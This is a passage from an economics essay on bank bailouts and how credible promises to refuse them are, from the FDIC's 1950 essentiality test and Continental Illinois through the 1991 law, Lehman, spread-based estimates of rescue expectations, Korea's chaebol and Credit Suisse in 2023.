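Three more rescues followed, in South Carolina, in Delaware and, in 1980, at First Pennsylvania, which had $9 billion in assets. That made five rescues among 84 failing banks in ten years, not the flood that the objecting director had feared. But the test was now being applied to banks very different from the only bank in a country town. Sprague later called the Unity decision an "irreversible turn".

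Hetzel quotes Sprague's remark that a bank could be bailed out if two of the three directors decided it should be, since no court challenge to the FDIC's judgement had succeeded. In practice, the test was closer to discretion than to commitment, because the directors could set it aside when they chose.

In 1982 Congress loosened the law further. The FDIC now had to find a bank essential only if rescuing it would cost more than liquidating it. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, assured Congress that the agencies would use the extra flexibility with great care. House staff later wrote that the main concern had been struggling savings banks, and that nobody seemed to have considered a rescue of one of the ten largest commercial banks.

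### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois, in Chicago, was the seventh-largest bank in the United States, with about $40 billion in assets. It had grown quickly by lending to businesses and had bought $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, a small bank in Oklahoma. Illinois law prevented it from opening branches, so it had few ordinary depositors and borrowed mostly from other banks and large investors, often for short periods. Deposit insurance covered only about a tenth of its funding.

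When Penn Square failed in July 1982, the FDIC held to its refusal of a wider rescue and paid only the insured depositors. Many of Penn Square's loans were nearly worthless, and the failure showed investors how much Continental stood to lose. Continental soon had trouble borrowing in the United States and turned to foreign lenders, who could withdraw their money faster. Refusing a wider rescue at Penn Square, where it was easy to refuse, had probably made it harder for the FDIC to refuse one at Continental, a much larger bank.

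In 1982, before the crisis, Volcker and C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, urged Continental's directors to change the bank's management and lending policy. William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC, recalled that the directors answered, "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame." The bank's size made the warning plausible, and the supervisors did not insist.

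Meanwhile the FDIC was trying to make large depositors more careful. In 1983 it began testing what it called a modified payoff. Insured depositors still got all their money, but everyone else got only a share, based on what the FDIC expected the bank's assets to fetch. If it expected 80 cents on the dollar, a depositor with $1 million above the insured limit would receive $800,000. The FDIC used the method 13 times, mostly in March and April 1984, and hoped to extend it to banks of every size.

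The run on Continental began in the second week of May. Large depositors moved their money electronically, and the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. On May 10 Conover said in a statement that he knew of no significant changes in the bank's operations that would justify the rumours. A week later he wrote to the FDIC urging a rescue.

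On May 17 the FDIC and a group of commercial banks lent Continental $2 billion. The FDIC also promised that no depositor or other general creditor would lose anything, although the legal limit on insurance was $100,000. Withdrawals continued anyway. In July the authorities announced a permanent plan, which the FDIC's *Continental Illinois National Bank and Trust Company* describes. The FDIC took over bad loans, put $1 billion of capital into the parent company in return for the right to an 80 percent stake, and replaced the senior managers. The shareholders eventually lost their investment. The FDIC lost about $1.1 billion, roughly 3 percent of the bank's assets, but it could not have known this at the time. In October 1984 the Congressional Budget Office's estimates ranged from a gain of $0.2 billion to a cost of $3.8 billion.

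The managers and owners therefore suffered much of what they would have suffered in a bankruptcy, which is the penalty that matters in Chari and Kehoe's model. The creditors, whom the modified payoff was supposed to make more careful, lost nothing, and the FDIC gave up the experiment.

### How much harm a refusal would have done

The FDIC based its case for the rescue on its estimate of what refusing would cost. Nearly 2,300 smaller banks had money at Continental, which provided them services such as clearing cheques. The FDIC counted 66 that had placed more than their entire equity there, and another 113 that had placed at least half. Equity is what a bank would have left after paying everyone it owes, so a bank that loses all of it is insolvent.

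The House staff objected that these figures ignored deposit insurance and what Continental's assets would have fetched. The objection is reasonable. If creditors had eventually recovered 90 cents on the dollar, a bank whose exposure to Continental equaled its equity would have lost only a tenth of that equity. Isaac replied that he had never claimed all these banks would fail, only that some would, and that liquidation would have frozen their money for a long time. Sprague recalled talk of between fifty and two hundred failures. Federal Reserve History reviews later studies of other banks' share prices, which found mixed but generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread.

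So refusing a rescue may have done much less damage than officials feared. They had only days to judge the danger. Overestimating it would lead to an expensive rescue that seemed to have worked, while underestimating it might cause a banking crisis. An official who is uncertain therefore has good reason to lean towards a rescue, and creditors can anticipate this.

To use its widest powers, the FDIC still had to find that Continental was essential to its community. In a memorandum, its acting general counsel argued that a bank's community was its trade area "plus the regional and national banking community". Staff of the House Committee on Banking, Finance and Urban Affairs doubted that Congress had meant "community" to be broad enough to cover the whole world. They warned that, on the counsel's reading, almost any bank with substantial business lending and ties to other banks could count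 as essential and be rescued with no limit on cost. The FDIC had followed the wording of the 1950 rule to a result that its drafters probably did not intend.

At a congressional hearing in September 1984, Conover admitted that "we don't have a way right now" to let the largest banks fail as small ones did. People took him to mean the eleven largest, though R Street Institute notes it is still unclear why he chose that number. Stewart McKinney, a congressman from Connecticut, replied, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." The phrase was not quite accurate, because Continental's owners and managers had lost their positions, and the FDIC's history suggests "too big to liquidate" instead. But after Conover's admission, creditors knew what to expect. Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later proposed "constructive ambiguity", under which no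 bank could be certain of a rescue. William Seidman, the FDIC's next chairman, said that the regulators agreed to this but that the markets knew the largest banks would always be protected.

### The 1991 law

By 1991 bank failures had drained the insurance fund, and some members of Congress wanted to ban the protection of uninsured depositors altogether. Most regulators, and many legislators, wanted to keep some flexibility for a crisis. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act (FDICIA) was a compromise with three main parts.

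One part of the law required supervisors to act early. It sorted banks into five categories by capital, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and required stricter treatment as a bank moved down. The lowest category was for banks whose capital was 2 percent of their assets or less. A bank with $100 million in assets would reach this point when it owed $98 million. Hetzel, writing as the law passed, reported that supervisors would have to close such a bank within 90 days. The aim was to close banks while they could still pay their depositors, so that there would be little need for a rescue.

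Another part governed the resolution of banks that failed anyway. Resolution is the legal procedure for winding down or restructuring a failing bank while its essential services continue. The FDIC had to choose the method that cost the insurance fund least, and it could not protect uninsured depositors if doing so would increase the fund's losses.

The last part was the systemic risk exception, an escape clause that lets the FDIC depart from the cheapest course in a crisis. It is much harder to use than the essentiality test.

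| | Essentiality test (1950) | Systemic risk exception (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | The bank is essential to adequate banking services in its community | The cheapest course would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and the proposed action would avoid or reduce the harm |
| Who must agree | Two of the FDIC's three directors | Two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and the Treasury secretary after consulting the president |
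| Limit on cost | None | No fixed limit, but banks must repay the loss through a special charge |

The Treasury secretary must also document the decision, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures*. These requirements make it hard to use the exception out of habit or as a favour, but they do less to address time inconsistency. In the two-date model at d = 0.5, twenty people who all care about society and see the same numbers would approve the bad plan, just as two would. The exception applies when the authorities think that refusing would do serious harm, which is also when they would most want to break a promise to refuse.

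### Closing banks late

The capital rules were supposed to prevent forbearance, in which a supervisor chooses not to apply a rule or penalty whose conditions have been met. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that supervisors in the 1980s often let troubled banks stay open, which in many cases increased the losses when the banks finally closed. Hetzel gives several reasons why they waited. People hurt by a closure complain loudly, while those who benefit seldom know it. Some troubled banks recover, so a supervisor who acts early may be accused of closing a bank that could have survived. When several agencies are involved, each would prefer that another take the blame.

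Supervisors seem to have kept delaying closures under the new law. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, studied 433 commercial banks that closed between 2007 and 2014 and estimated what would have happened under a stricter closure rule. Their upper estimate is that delay cost $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the FDIC expected the closures to cost. The study covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that recovered because a supervisor gave them time. Even a much lower figure could suggest that the automatic rules were not working as Congress had intended.

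One likely reason is that the trigger depends on how a bank values its own loans. A bank that is slow to admit that borrowers won't repay can report adequate capital when it is insolvent. The rule therefore leaves plenty of discretion over when capital has reached 2 percent, even though it leaves none after that. This problem was known before the law passed. Hetzel cites a finding that only 6 percent of the banks that failed in 1985 had reported themselves insolvent that year. Cole and White accordingly want supervisors to make banks recognise their losses sooner.

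Supervisors' own preferences probably matter too. Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, fitted a model in which regulators weigh their dislike of closing a bank against the risk that waiting will cost the insurance fund more. They found that a desire to put off costs helped explain the delays. This desire is closer to Strotz's weakness of will than to time inconsistency in the sense used here, since it would delay closures even if no banker or depositor expected a delay. Most of these 433 banks were small, so fear of a national crisis is unlikely to explain much of the delay.

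### The exception in 2008 and 2023

The authorities did not use the systemic risk exception until September 2008, when they invoked it to help Citigroup buy Wachovia. Wells Fargo bought Wachovia instead, without FDIC support. In October, at the height of the crisis that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the rescue of the insurer AIG, they used the exception to guarantee new bank debt and the accounts that businesses use for payments. In November they used it for Citigroup itself, agreeing to share losses on about $300 billion of its assets. In January 2009 they announced a similar arrangement for about $118 billion of assets at Bank of America, but it never took final effect.

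In March 2023, federal officials used the systemic risk exception for two banks much smaller than Citigroup. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, and Signature Bank on Sunday, March 12. Both were among the 30 largest banks in the country, according to GAO (2023), but few people would have called either too big to fail. Together they had about $231 billion in uninsured deposits.

On Friday, March 10, 2023, the FDIC announced that Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors would get part of their money within a week and a claim on the rest, much like the modified payoff of 1984. By Sunday evening, the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve had voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception and the Treasury secretary had approved it, completing the elaborate procedure set up in 1991. Every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank would be paid in full.

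The authorities worried about businesses as well as other banks. According to American Banker's report on GAO's review, many of the uninsured depositors were companies that might have been unable to pay their staff and suppliers. Payroll firms also used Silicon Valley Bank, so its failure delayed wages at companies that had no account there. Businesses can therefore depend heavily on a bank of moderate size, and that dependence may be hard to see beforehand.

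In March 2024 the FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors would cost $19.2 billion. By September 2025 the estimate had fallen to about $16.7 billion, according to Orrick's *FDIC approves interim final rule on collection of special assessment* (2025), and the FDIC is recovering this from other banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024) points out that without the exception the uninsured depositors would have borne the loss. At the later estimate, they would have lost about 7 cents on the dollar.

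Most companies could survive losing 7 percent of a deposit. The greater danger was that they would have to wait for the other 93 percent, and that depositors at other banks would run because they feared the same. If so, the authorities could reduce the harm from refusing a bailout, while still refusing, by paying out most of the money at once. The FDIC tried to do this with its Friday announcement, but it did not say how much depositors would get, and a company with wages due might not be able to wait a week. Even a quick and generous payment might not have calmed depositors at other banks.

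GAO concluded that the decision likely prevented further instability, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). But GAO also said that protecting all deposits can create moral hazard, and that it was unclear how its indicators of financial stability would have moved without the exception. Reviewers will nearly always face this uncertainty, because nobody observes the crisis that a rescue may have prevented. So the required review can show whether officials followed the procedure, but it can rarely show that they were wrong.

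The capital triggers were little help in 2023 because runs brought down both banks before their reported capital had fallen far enough to force a closure. GAO had recommended in 2011 that the agencies add triggers not based on capital, as FedFin (2023) notes.

### Small banks and large ones

The 1991 law did change what happened to uninsured depositors at ordinary banks. The FDIC left them unprotected in 19 percent of the cases it handled between 1986 and 1991, and in 62 percent between 1992 and 1994. Support for open banks also almost disappeared, partly because a 1993 law barred the FDIC from using the insurance fund to benefit shareholders. The comparison covers only a few years, and conditions in banking were improving, but a change this large is hard to explain without the 1991 law.

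Even among small banks, the capital rule, which was meant to close banks early, seems to have worked much less well than the least-cost rule, which governs who bears the loss. This may be because the least-cost rule applies once a bank has failed, when there is little left to argue about, while the capital rule requires an official to declare that a bank is failing.

Factors other than size also mattered among large banks. Washington Mutual, which failed in September 2008, was far larger than Silicon Valley Bank, but the FDIC counts it as a non-systemic failure. JPMorgan Chase bought it and took on all its deposits at no cost to the insurance fund, while many of its bondholders lost money. The authorities could refuse to protect the bondholders because they had a good fallback for everyone else. Four days later, they invoked the exception for Wachovia.

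Refusing to cover uninsured deposits at most small banks had never been very harmful to society. The FDIC had often covered them anyway, to avoid local disruption and because selling the whole bank was convenient. A rule could stop this fairly easily, since officials had no overwhelming reason to break it. At Citigroup, and at Silicon Valley Bank once the run had begun, officials believed that a refusal would do serious damage, and the law allowed an exception in such cases. So the 1991 law probably did most to strengthen the refusals that were already closest to credible.

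Congress may have been right to leave the exception in. If Keister is right that banning bailouts can make runs more likely, a law without the exception might have produced a worse crisis in 2008, or an emergency repeal. But with the exception, a large depositor can't tell from the statute whether the FDIC will refuse to protect him. He has to guess how frightened the authorities will be, and in March 2023 the FDIC's answer changed between Friday and Sunday.

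## Lehman Brothers, AIG and what creditors came to expect

In 2008, creditors of large American financial firms repeatedly had to guess whether the authorities would refuse a rescue, and the answer kept changing. In March the investment bank Bear Stearns ran short of cash. The Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy it by taking on most of the risk of about $30 billion of Bear's assets. The Fed also began lending to other investment banks through a new programme, the Primary Dealer Credit Facility. The rescue spared Bear's creditors the heavy losses that its shareholders took.

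Gary Stern and Ron Feldman, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, thought the rescue was justified but expected it to make creditors of other large firms less careful, because many would now count on similar help. They doubted that procedural hurdles like those in the 1991 law would change this, because officials had voted on the record and consulted other agencies before helping Bear Stearns.

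By September the investment bank Lehman Brothers was in similar trouble. It had about $600 billion in assets, including real estate investments that were losing value, and it depended on short-term loans that lenders could decline to renew. Over the weekend of September 13 and 14, officials tried to arrange a sale to the British bank Barclays. British regulators would not approve the deal without a vote of Barclays' shareholders, which would have taken a month or two to organise. The Federal Reserve did not lend Lehman the money to keep operating until then, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15.

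Within about a day, the refusal to rescue Lehman was no longer a guide to what officials would do. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments. Within three weeks Congress had authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and the Treasury used much of it to put capital into banks.

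### Choice or lack of legal power

Officials have given two explanations for refusing to rescue Lehman, and *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball 2016) traces how one replaced the other. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had declined to commit public funds. He said that Lehman's troubles were well known and that "investors and counterparties had had time to take precautionary measures." On this account, refusing was a choice, and a reasonable one if creditors had prepared, because it would then do little harm.

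On October 7 Bernanke gave a different reason, and he has kept to it since. The law allowed the Federal Reserve to lend to an investment bank in an emergency only against satisfactory security, and he said Lehman didn't have enough. In 2010 he told the official inquiry into the crisis that saving Lehman would have meant breaking the law. He also said he regretted his earlier testimony, because it had supported the mistaken impression that the Federal Reserve could have done something. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, told reporters on the day of the bankruptcy that he did not take moral hazard lightly, but he too later said that the government had lacked the power to save Lehman.

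Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the legal explanation is wrong. He found no evidence in the records of that weekend that anyone checked whether Lehman's collateral was adequate, or that legal doubts held officials back. Bernanke did not give the inquiry a dollar figure for the shortfall when it asked for one. The general counsel of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York testified that a loan to Lehman's parent company "was never seriously considered."

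Ball also worked out what a loan would have required. Lehman's assets and its debts were each worth roughly $570 billion on realistic valuations, and $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year. If Lehman had had to repay all its other debt at once without selling anything, it would have needed to borrow $455 billion and could have pledged assets worth $570 billion. Those assets could have lost a fifth of their value and still covered the loan. Ball thinks Lehman actually needed much less, about $88 billion to keep operating for some weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the existing lending programme accepted.

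The Federal Reserve did not let Lehman's London business borrow through that programme, although a week later it let the London businesses of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so. It did lend to Lehman's New York brokerage, but only against assets that had been on the brokerage's books the previous Friday, so the brokerage couldn't gather collateral from the rest of the group.

Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* disagrees with Ball, doubting that Lehman was solvent, that the Federal Reserve could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have done much to limit the crisis. Lehman's solvency is uncertain even on Ball's estimates, which put its equity between −$2 billion and +$13 billion on a balance sheet of nearly $600 billion. But by his reading the law did not then require a borrower to be solvent, and a secured loan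 could have been safe even if Lehman was insolvent, because the holders of its $115 billion of long-term debt would have borne losses first. Solvency matters more to whether a loan would have saved Lehman or only delayed its failure.

Ball seems to have the better case on the narrower question of what officials were thinking. If a legal obstacle had decided the matter, there should be some trace of it in the records, and Bernanke would probably have mentioned it to Congress in September. Ball argues that Paulson made the decision, influenced by political opposition to another bailout, and that officials did not fully foresee the damage.

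If Ball is right, officials behaved as if *d* in the two-date model was low when they refused to rescue Lehman, and they learned within days that it was high. They were not keeping a promise despite the harm, so a creditor who understood this would not expect them to make the same mistake with the next firm. If Bernanke is right, they refused because of a legal constraint, which is closer to a commitment. But that constraint did not last long either, because Congress had provided money for rescues by early October. Under either account, Lehman gave creditors no strong reason to expect future refusals, yet what they charged did change.

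### Working out expectations from borrowing costs

Nobody can observe directly how likely creditors think a rescue is, but they lend more cheaply if they expect one. The credit spread is the extra interest that a borrower pays compared with a very safe one. Leaving aside any reward for bearing risk, the spread for one year should be roughly

*S* = *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*),

where *p* is the chance that the bank becomes insolvent, *L* is the share of their money that creditors lose if nobody rescues it, and *r* is the chance of a rescue.

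Suppose *p* is 2%, *L* is 50% and *r* is 90%. The spread is then 0.1%, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If creditors lower their estimate of *r* to 80%, the spread doubles to 20 basis points. When rescue is very likely, even a modest fall in its probability can raise the spread by a large proportion.

Duffie (2020), in *Still Too Big to Fail?*, reports that before the crisis the largest banks paid only about 10 basis points on average for one-year funding. This doesn't prove that creditors expected a rescue, because they would have asked for the same 10 basis points if they had thought a rescue impossible and the chance of insolvency only 0.2%. A researcher therefore needs a separate measure of *p*, and ideally of *L*.

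One approach is to look at days when expectations of a rescue must have changed. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2014) found that spreads rose more for large financial institutions than for small ones after Lehman's collapse, and fell more for large institutions after the Bear Stearns rescue and the adoption of TARP. So creditors responded to the refusal, but also to the rescues before and after it. Finding out what they believed once the crisis was over requires following prices for much longer.

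### Estimates for the largest American banks

The most detailed long-run study is *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025). It covers, from 2001 to 2022, six of the American banks that regulators class as globally systemically important: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. It uses each bank's accounts and the prices of its debt, its shares and options on its shares to fit a model of how investors value the bank.

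Share and option prices help because rescues usually spare creditors but not shareholders. In an earlier version of the model, a rescue restores the bonds to full value and gives the government all the shares. Shareholders therefore lose everything once the bank is insolvent, whether or not it is rescued, so researchers can use share prices to estimate the danger of insolvency. They can then use debt prices to work out how much creditors charge for that danger.

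Berndt and colleagues found that, for the same risk of insolvency, these banks paid roughly 170% more after the crisis than before for wholesale debt, which is money borrowed from large investors rather than ordinary depositors. A bank that had paid 10 basis points would now pay about 27. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the implied chance that the government would let an insolvent bank's creditors take losses rose from about 5% before the crisis to around 10% afterwards, and eventually to as much as 20%. The estimated chance of a rescue still averaged about 87%.

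These figures are broadly consistent, because a fall in the chance of a rescue from 95% to 87% raises the chance of no rescue from 5% to 13%. In the formula above, that alone would make the spread 2.6 times as large, an increase of 160%.

The level of these probabilities is much less certain than the change in them. In their 2019 slides for *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu explain that creditors' losses in a large bank's failure are hard to estimate, so the data could not determine the chance of a rescue both before and after the crisis. They therefore assumed a value for the later period and used it to calculate the earlier one. The last column below is derived from their figures.

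| Assumed chance of rescue after the crisis | Implied chance before it | Chance of no rescue, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 56% | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 63% | 2.2 times |
| 30% | 67% | 2.1 times |

In 2020 Duffie described the data as consistent with a fall in the chance of a rescue from 65% to about 20%, whereas the published fall was from about 95% to 87%. In every version, though, the chance of no rescue at least roughly doubles.

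Whether a promise deters anyone depends heavily on how likely creditors think refusal is. If they think like the uncertain proposer in the two-date model, who holds back only when the chance of refusal is at least 50%, a rise from 5% to 13% would change what they charge a reckless bank but not whether they lend to it. A rise from 35% to 80% would change both. Real creditors don't share a single threshold, and higher borrowing costs discourage some risk-taking at any level. But these studies give much better evidence that the promise became more credible than that it became credible enough to deter creditors from lending.

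The probabilities also come from prices, which reflect both what investors believe and how much they dislike losing money in a crisis. Investors might think a refusal is unlikely and still demand a high return for bearing the risk. An implied probability of 13% therefore doesn't mean that investors expect the government to refuse in 13 cases out of 100.

### What the prices cannot separate

The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, uses this research to argue that any implicit guarantee has weakened significantly. It notes that the cost of insuring against a large bank's default rose from about 0.25% a year in 2007 to about 1% in 2022, while the banks' capital more than tripled. If the banks had become safer, it argues, creditors must have expected larger losses in a failure. The argument has some merit, but the Forum leaves out the estimate that a rescue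 remained about 87% likely.

Creditors before 2008 may instead have failed to imagine that they would need a rescue, then learned from Lehman's bankruptcy that large banks can become insolvent. *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi 2026) tests this by estimating the chance of insolvency from the price of an option that pays out only if the bank's share price collapses. The price reflects how likely investors think a collapse is. By about 2012 this measure had returned to its level before the crisis but spreads had not, so a lasting fear of insolvency doesn't explain the higher spreads well.

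The spread divided by the chance of insolvency is the share of their money that creditors expect to lose if the bank becomes insolvent. If the spread is 1% and the chance of insolvency is 4%, they expect to lose 25%. That could be a certain loss of a quarter or an even chance of losing half, so prices alone don't show whether creditors think a rescue is less likely or expect to lose more without one. Lehman's bankruptcy may have changed beliefs about both, since its bonds were soon worth only about 9 cents on the dollar.

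Falasconi addresses this by adding a model of how banks react. If creditors stop expecting a rescue, borrowing costs rise, so banks borrow less and become safer. If the banks' assets get worse, borrowing costs also rise, but the banks become more likely to fail. Higher spreads with a steady or falling chance of insolvency therefore suggest that creditors are less confident of a rescue.

On this reasoning, the average spread rose by 34 basis points between the years before 2008 and those after 2010. Lower expectations of a rescue added 28 points and weaker assets added 18, while stricter capital rules subtracted about 12. The implied chance of a rescue fell from about 94% before the crisis to 75% around the time of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law of 2010, and later recovered to about 85%. These levels are close to those of Berndt and colleagues, who used a different method,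 but they still depend on the model, which for instance treats changes in the chance of a rescue as unrelated to the state of the economy. Falasconi argues that this, if anything, makes the estimated effect of bailout expectations too small.

### Why one group of researchers changed its conclusion

Acharya and colleagues instead measured how strongly a firm's spread responds when the firm becomes riskier. Creditors who expect to bear losses should charge a risky firm much more than a safe one, while those who expect a rescue have little reason to distinguish between them. Suppose two firms become riskier, so that without a rescue creditors would expect to lose an extra 1% a year on each. The firm that nobody expects the government to save would pay 100 basis points more, and one with a 90% chance of rescue would pay only 10 more.

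Spreads on bonds traded from 1990 to 2012 responded to risk at most financial institutions, but much less at the largest. Acharya and colleagues estimated that the largest had a borrowing advantage of about 30 basis points a year on average, with a peak of more than 100 in 2009. The advantage was worth about $30 billion a year in total. Large firms outside finance had no similar advantage, so size alone did not explain it. The researchers also concluded that passing the Dodd-Frank Act had done little to reduce expectations of support.

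The researchers have since revised this finding, though people still cite it as evidence against a decline. The 2022 version of Acharya, Anginer and Warburton's *The End of Market Discipline?* extends the data to 2020 and finds no significant difference after 2012 between large and small financial firms in how spreads responded to risk. The two versions are compatible because the first covered only the passage of the law and a short time afterwards, while regulators spent years writing the rules and plans the law required.

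The later version's results match those of Berndt and colleagues on the direction in which creditors' expectations changed, but match less well on where those expectations ended up. If creditors of the largest banks still thought a rescue 87% likely, those banks' spreads should have responded to risk much more weakly than those of small firms. Acharya and colleagues count the top tenth of financial firms by assets as large, a much broader group than six giant banks, so they might have missed a difference confined to the giants. Most of the years from 2012 to 2020 were also calm, with fewer large changes in risk, so failing to find a difference in that period is weaker evidence than finding one would be.

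Comparing firms also fails to detect any guarantee that they share. When the pandemic hit financial markets in March and April 2020, Acharya and colleagues found that official support moved the spreads of large and small institutions about equally. They take this as a sign that large banks no longer enjoyed special treatment. However, the support was broad, and the Federal Reserve even offered to buy the bonds of companies outside finance. In the 2025 version, Falasconi notes that the implied chance of insolvency jumped at the time while the cost of default insurance rose only modestly, and suggests that hopes of a rescue may have risen for a while. Both findings could be correct if creditors expected the government to help everybody.

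### Lehman's failure or the new law

If expectations of a rescue fell after 2008, the refusal to rescue Lehman may not have been the cause. The Dodd-Frank Act gave the FDIC power to take over the parent company of a failing financial group, impose losses on the parent's creditors and keep the operating businesses open. Regulators in other countries adopted similar plans. Creditors may have come to expect losses because officials had a less harmful way to impose them.

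The difference matters to anyone who wants to make a refusal believable. If Lehman's failure changed creditors' minds, an institution can become credible by refusing once, even though refusing does great damage. If the new procedures changed their minds, the institution has to make refusing less damaging, which in the two-date model means lowering *d*. Duffie attributes the damage from Lehman's bankruptcy partly to the lack of any safe procedure for a failing firm of that size. Creditors who had expected the government to fear such damage misjudged only how the government would act, since the damage did occur.

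Falasconi estimates that the chance of a rescue fell around Lehman's collapse in late 2008, then fell further and more lastingly as the reform took shape in 2009 and 2010. This suggests that both contributed. But the estimates are annual, and 2008 and 2009 also brought TARP and many other measures, so the timing can't show how much each contributed. The later rise back to about 85% fits better with procedures that nobody had yet tried on a very large bank than with a lasting lesson from Lehman.

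These estimates also do not show what creditors believe now. Falasconi's estimates of the chance of a rescue cover 2004 to 2015. Berndt told the ANU College of Business and Economics that her study ends in 2022. It therefore leaves out the rescues of March 2023, which included the takeover of Credit Suisse in Switzerland. The American decision on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank would not necessarily have reassured bondholders at the largest banks, since it left shareholders and some bondholders unprotected.

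### A promise without a procedure in Korea

South Korea in the late 1990s shows what a promise can do when officials have no safer way to handle a large failure. The country's biggest companies belonged to family-controlled groups called chaebol. In 1996 the five largest groups had combined sales equal to half of GDP, though sales and GDP don't measure the same thing. When a financial crisis struck at the end of 1997, the government asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for help. In return, it promised in writing not to use subsidies or tax privileges to bail out individual companies.

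Gormley, Johnson and Rhee (2014), in *Ending "Too Big To Fail"*, consider this promise more credible than most. The IMF and the US Treasury had insisted on it, the incoming president had long opposed the chaebol's political power, and the government let some smaller groups go bankrupt, including the 27th largest. Investors still lent heavily to the biggest groups. In 1998, as banks cut lending, households moved savings from deposits into funds that bought corporate bonds. Of the net bond financing raised by companies in the study, 53% went to companies in the five largest groups and 11% to those in the next 25.

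Gormley and colleagues compared companies within the same industry, accounting for size, debts and management structure, and found that chaebol companies still borrowed more, and more cheaply. Investors had some ability to spot danger outside the chaebol, where companies that later went bankrupt had paid higher interest than the rest. But chaebol companies that later went bankrupt had paid less than other chaebol companies. Chaebol companies also defaulted more often overall than companies outside the chaebol.

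Investors might have lent to a chaebol company because they expected the rest of its group to pay its debts. But the IMF agreement banned new guarantees of this kind, and the extra borrowing remained when Gormley and colleagues treated each group as a single borrower. They could not observe what investors believed, so they inferred it by ruling out other explanations. The difference in interest rates between the top five groups and independent companies was not statistically significant on its own, and became clear only after they adjusted for other differences between them.

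In July 1999 Daewoo, the third-largest group, collapsed. A publicly funded agency bought up its bad debts, and investors recovered about 95% of their money. A year later the government used a state bank to buy bonds from Hyundai, the largest group, which could no longer renew its debts. In both cases the government feared another crisis.

The IMF could let the government off its promise, like the third party to the bet in Schelling's house example. It was lending to stabilise the Korean economy, so it presumably had little wish to enforce the promise at the risk of another collapse. Investors also made the promise harder to keep by lending so much to the largest groups. Their loans helped these groups survive 1998 and become even larger relative to the economy, and put household savings at risk if the groups failed. As with the houses on the flood plain, each loan made in the expectation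 of a rescue made a rescue harder to refuse. The government seems to have noticed the danger, because in October 1998 it limited how many bonds chaebol companies could issue, but by then Daewoo was already one of the largest borrowers.

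## Credit Suisse in 2023 and the resolution plan that was not used

South Korea's government promised not to rescue the chaebol when it had no safe way to let one fail. Switzerland spent more than a decade preparing a way to let either of its two global banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, fail safely. When Credit Suisse came close to failing in March 2023, the supervisor had the papers for the resolution plan ready to sign, but the authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

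### What Switzerland had prepared

The Swiss state rescued UBS in 2008 and then wrote rules meant to make another rescue unnecessary. According to *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), a report by the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA, large banks had to hold more capital and issue two kinds of bond that could absorb losses. AT1 (Additional Tier 1) bonds pay interest like other debt, but they lose their value or turn into shares if the bank's capital falls too low, if the bank takes public support, or if FINMA orders this to prevent insolvency. Bail-in bonds are ordinary debt that FINMA can turn into shares when it intervenes.

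Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, of which 10 are bail-in bonds. If it loses 5, its owners have nothing left. Turning the bail-in bonds into shares cuts its debts to 85, which gives it 10 of capital without anyone putting in new money.

Credit Suisse's top company issued these bonds and owned the parent bank, which owned the foreign subsidiaries and a separate Swiss bank. FINMA could therefore recapitalise the whole group by intervening only in the top company, while the group's banks stayed open. If that failed, an emergency plan would keep Swiss deposits, loans and payments going while the rest of the group went bankrupt.

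The plan still involved public help. Converting bonds gives a bank capital but no cash, and a bank facing a run needs cash. FINMA expected that the Swiss National Bank (SNB), the central bank, would have to lend heavily to Credit Suisse under the plan too, with a government guarantee. The state was supposed to deny protection only to the shareholders and bondholders.

### Four options for one weekend

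Credit Suisse met its capital requirements to the end, but after years of scandals and losses its customers stopped trusting it. They withdrew CHF 138 billion in the last quarter of 2022, and the withdrawals sped up again in mid-March 2023, after the American bank failures. By Friday, March 17, the bank had lost access to the foreign exchange market.

FINMA lists four options for that weekend:

- UBS could take over Credit Suisse.
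- FINMA could restructure it under the prepared plan.
- The government could nationalise it.
- FINMA could put the group into bankruptcy and activate the Swiss emergency plan.

The serious choice was between the takeover and the restructuring. FINMA prepared the bankruptcy only in case a restructuring looked unlikely to succeed, and the government worked on nationalisation but did not favour it. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said a state can take years or even decades to get out of owning a bank, BNN Bloomberg reported.

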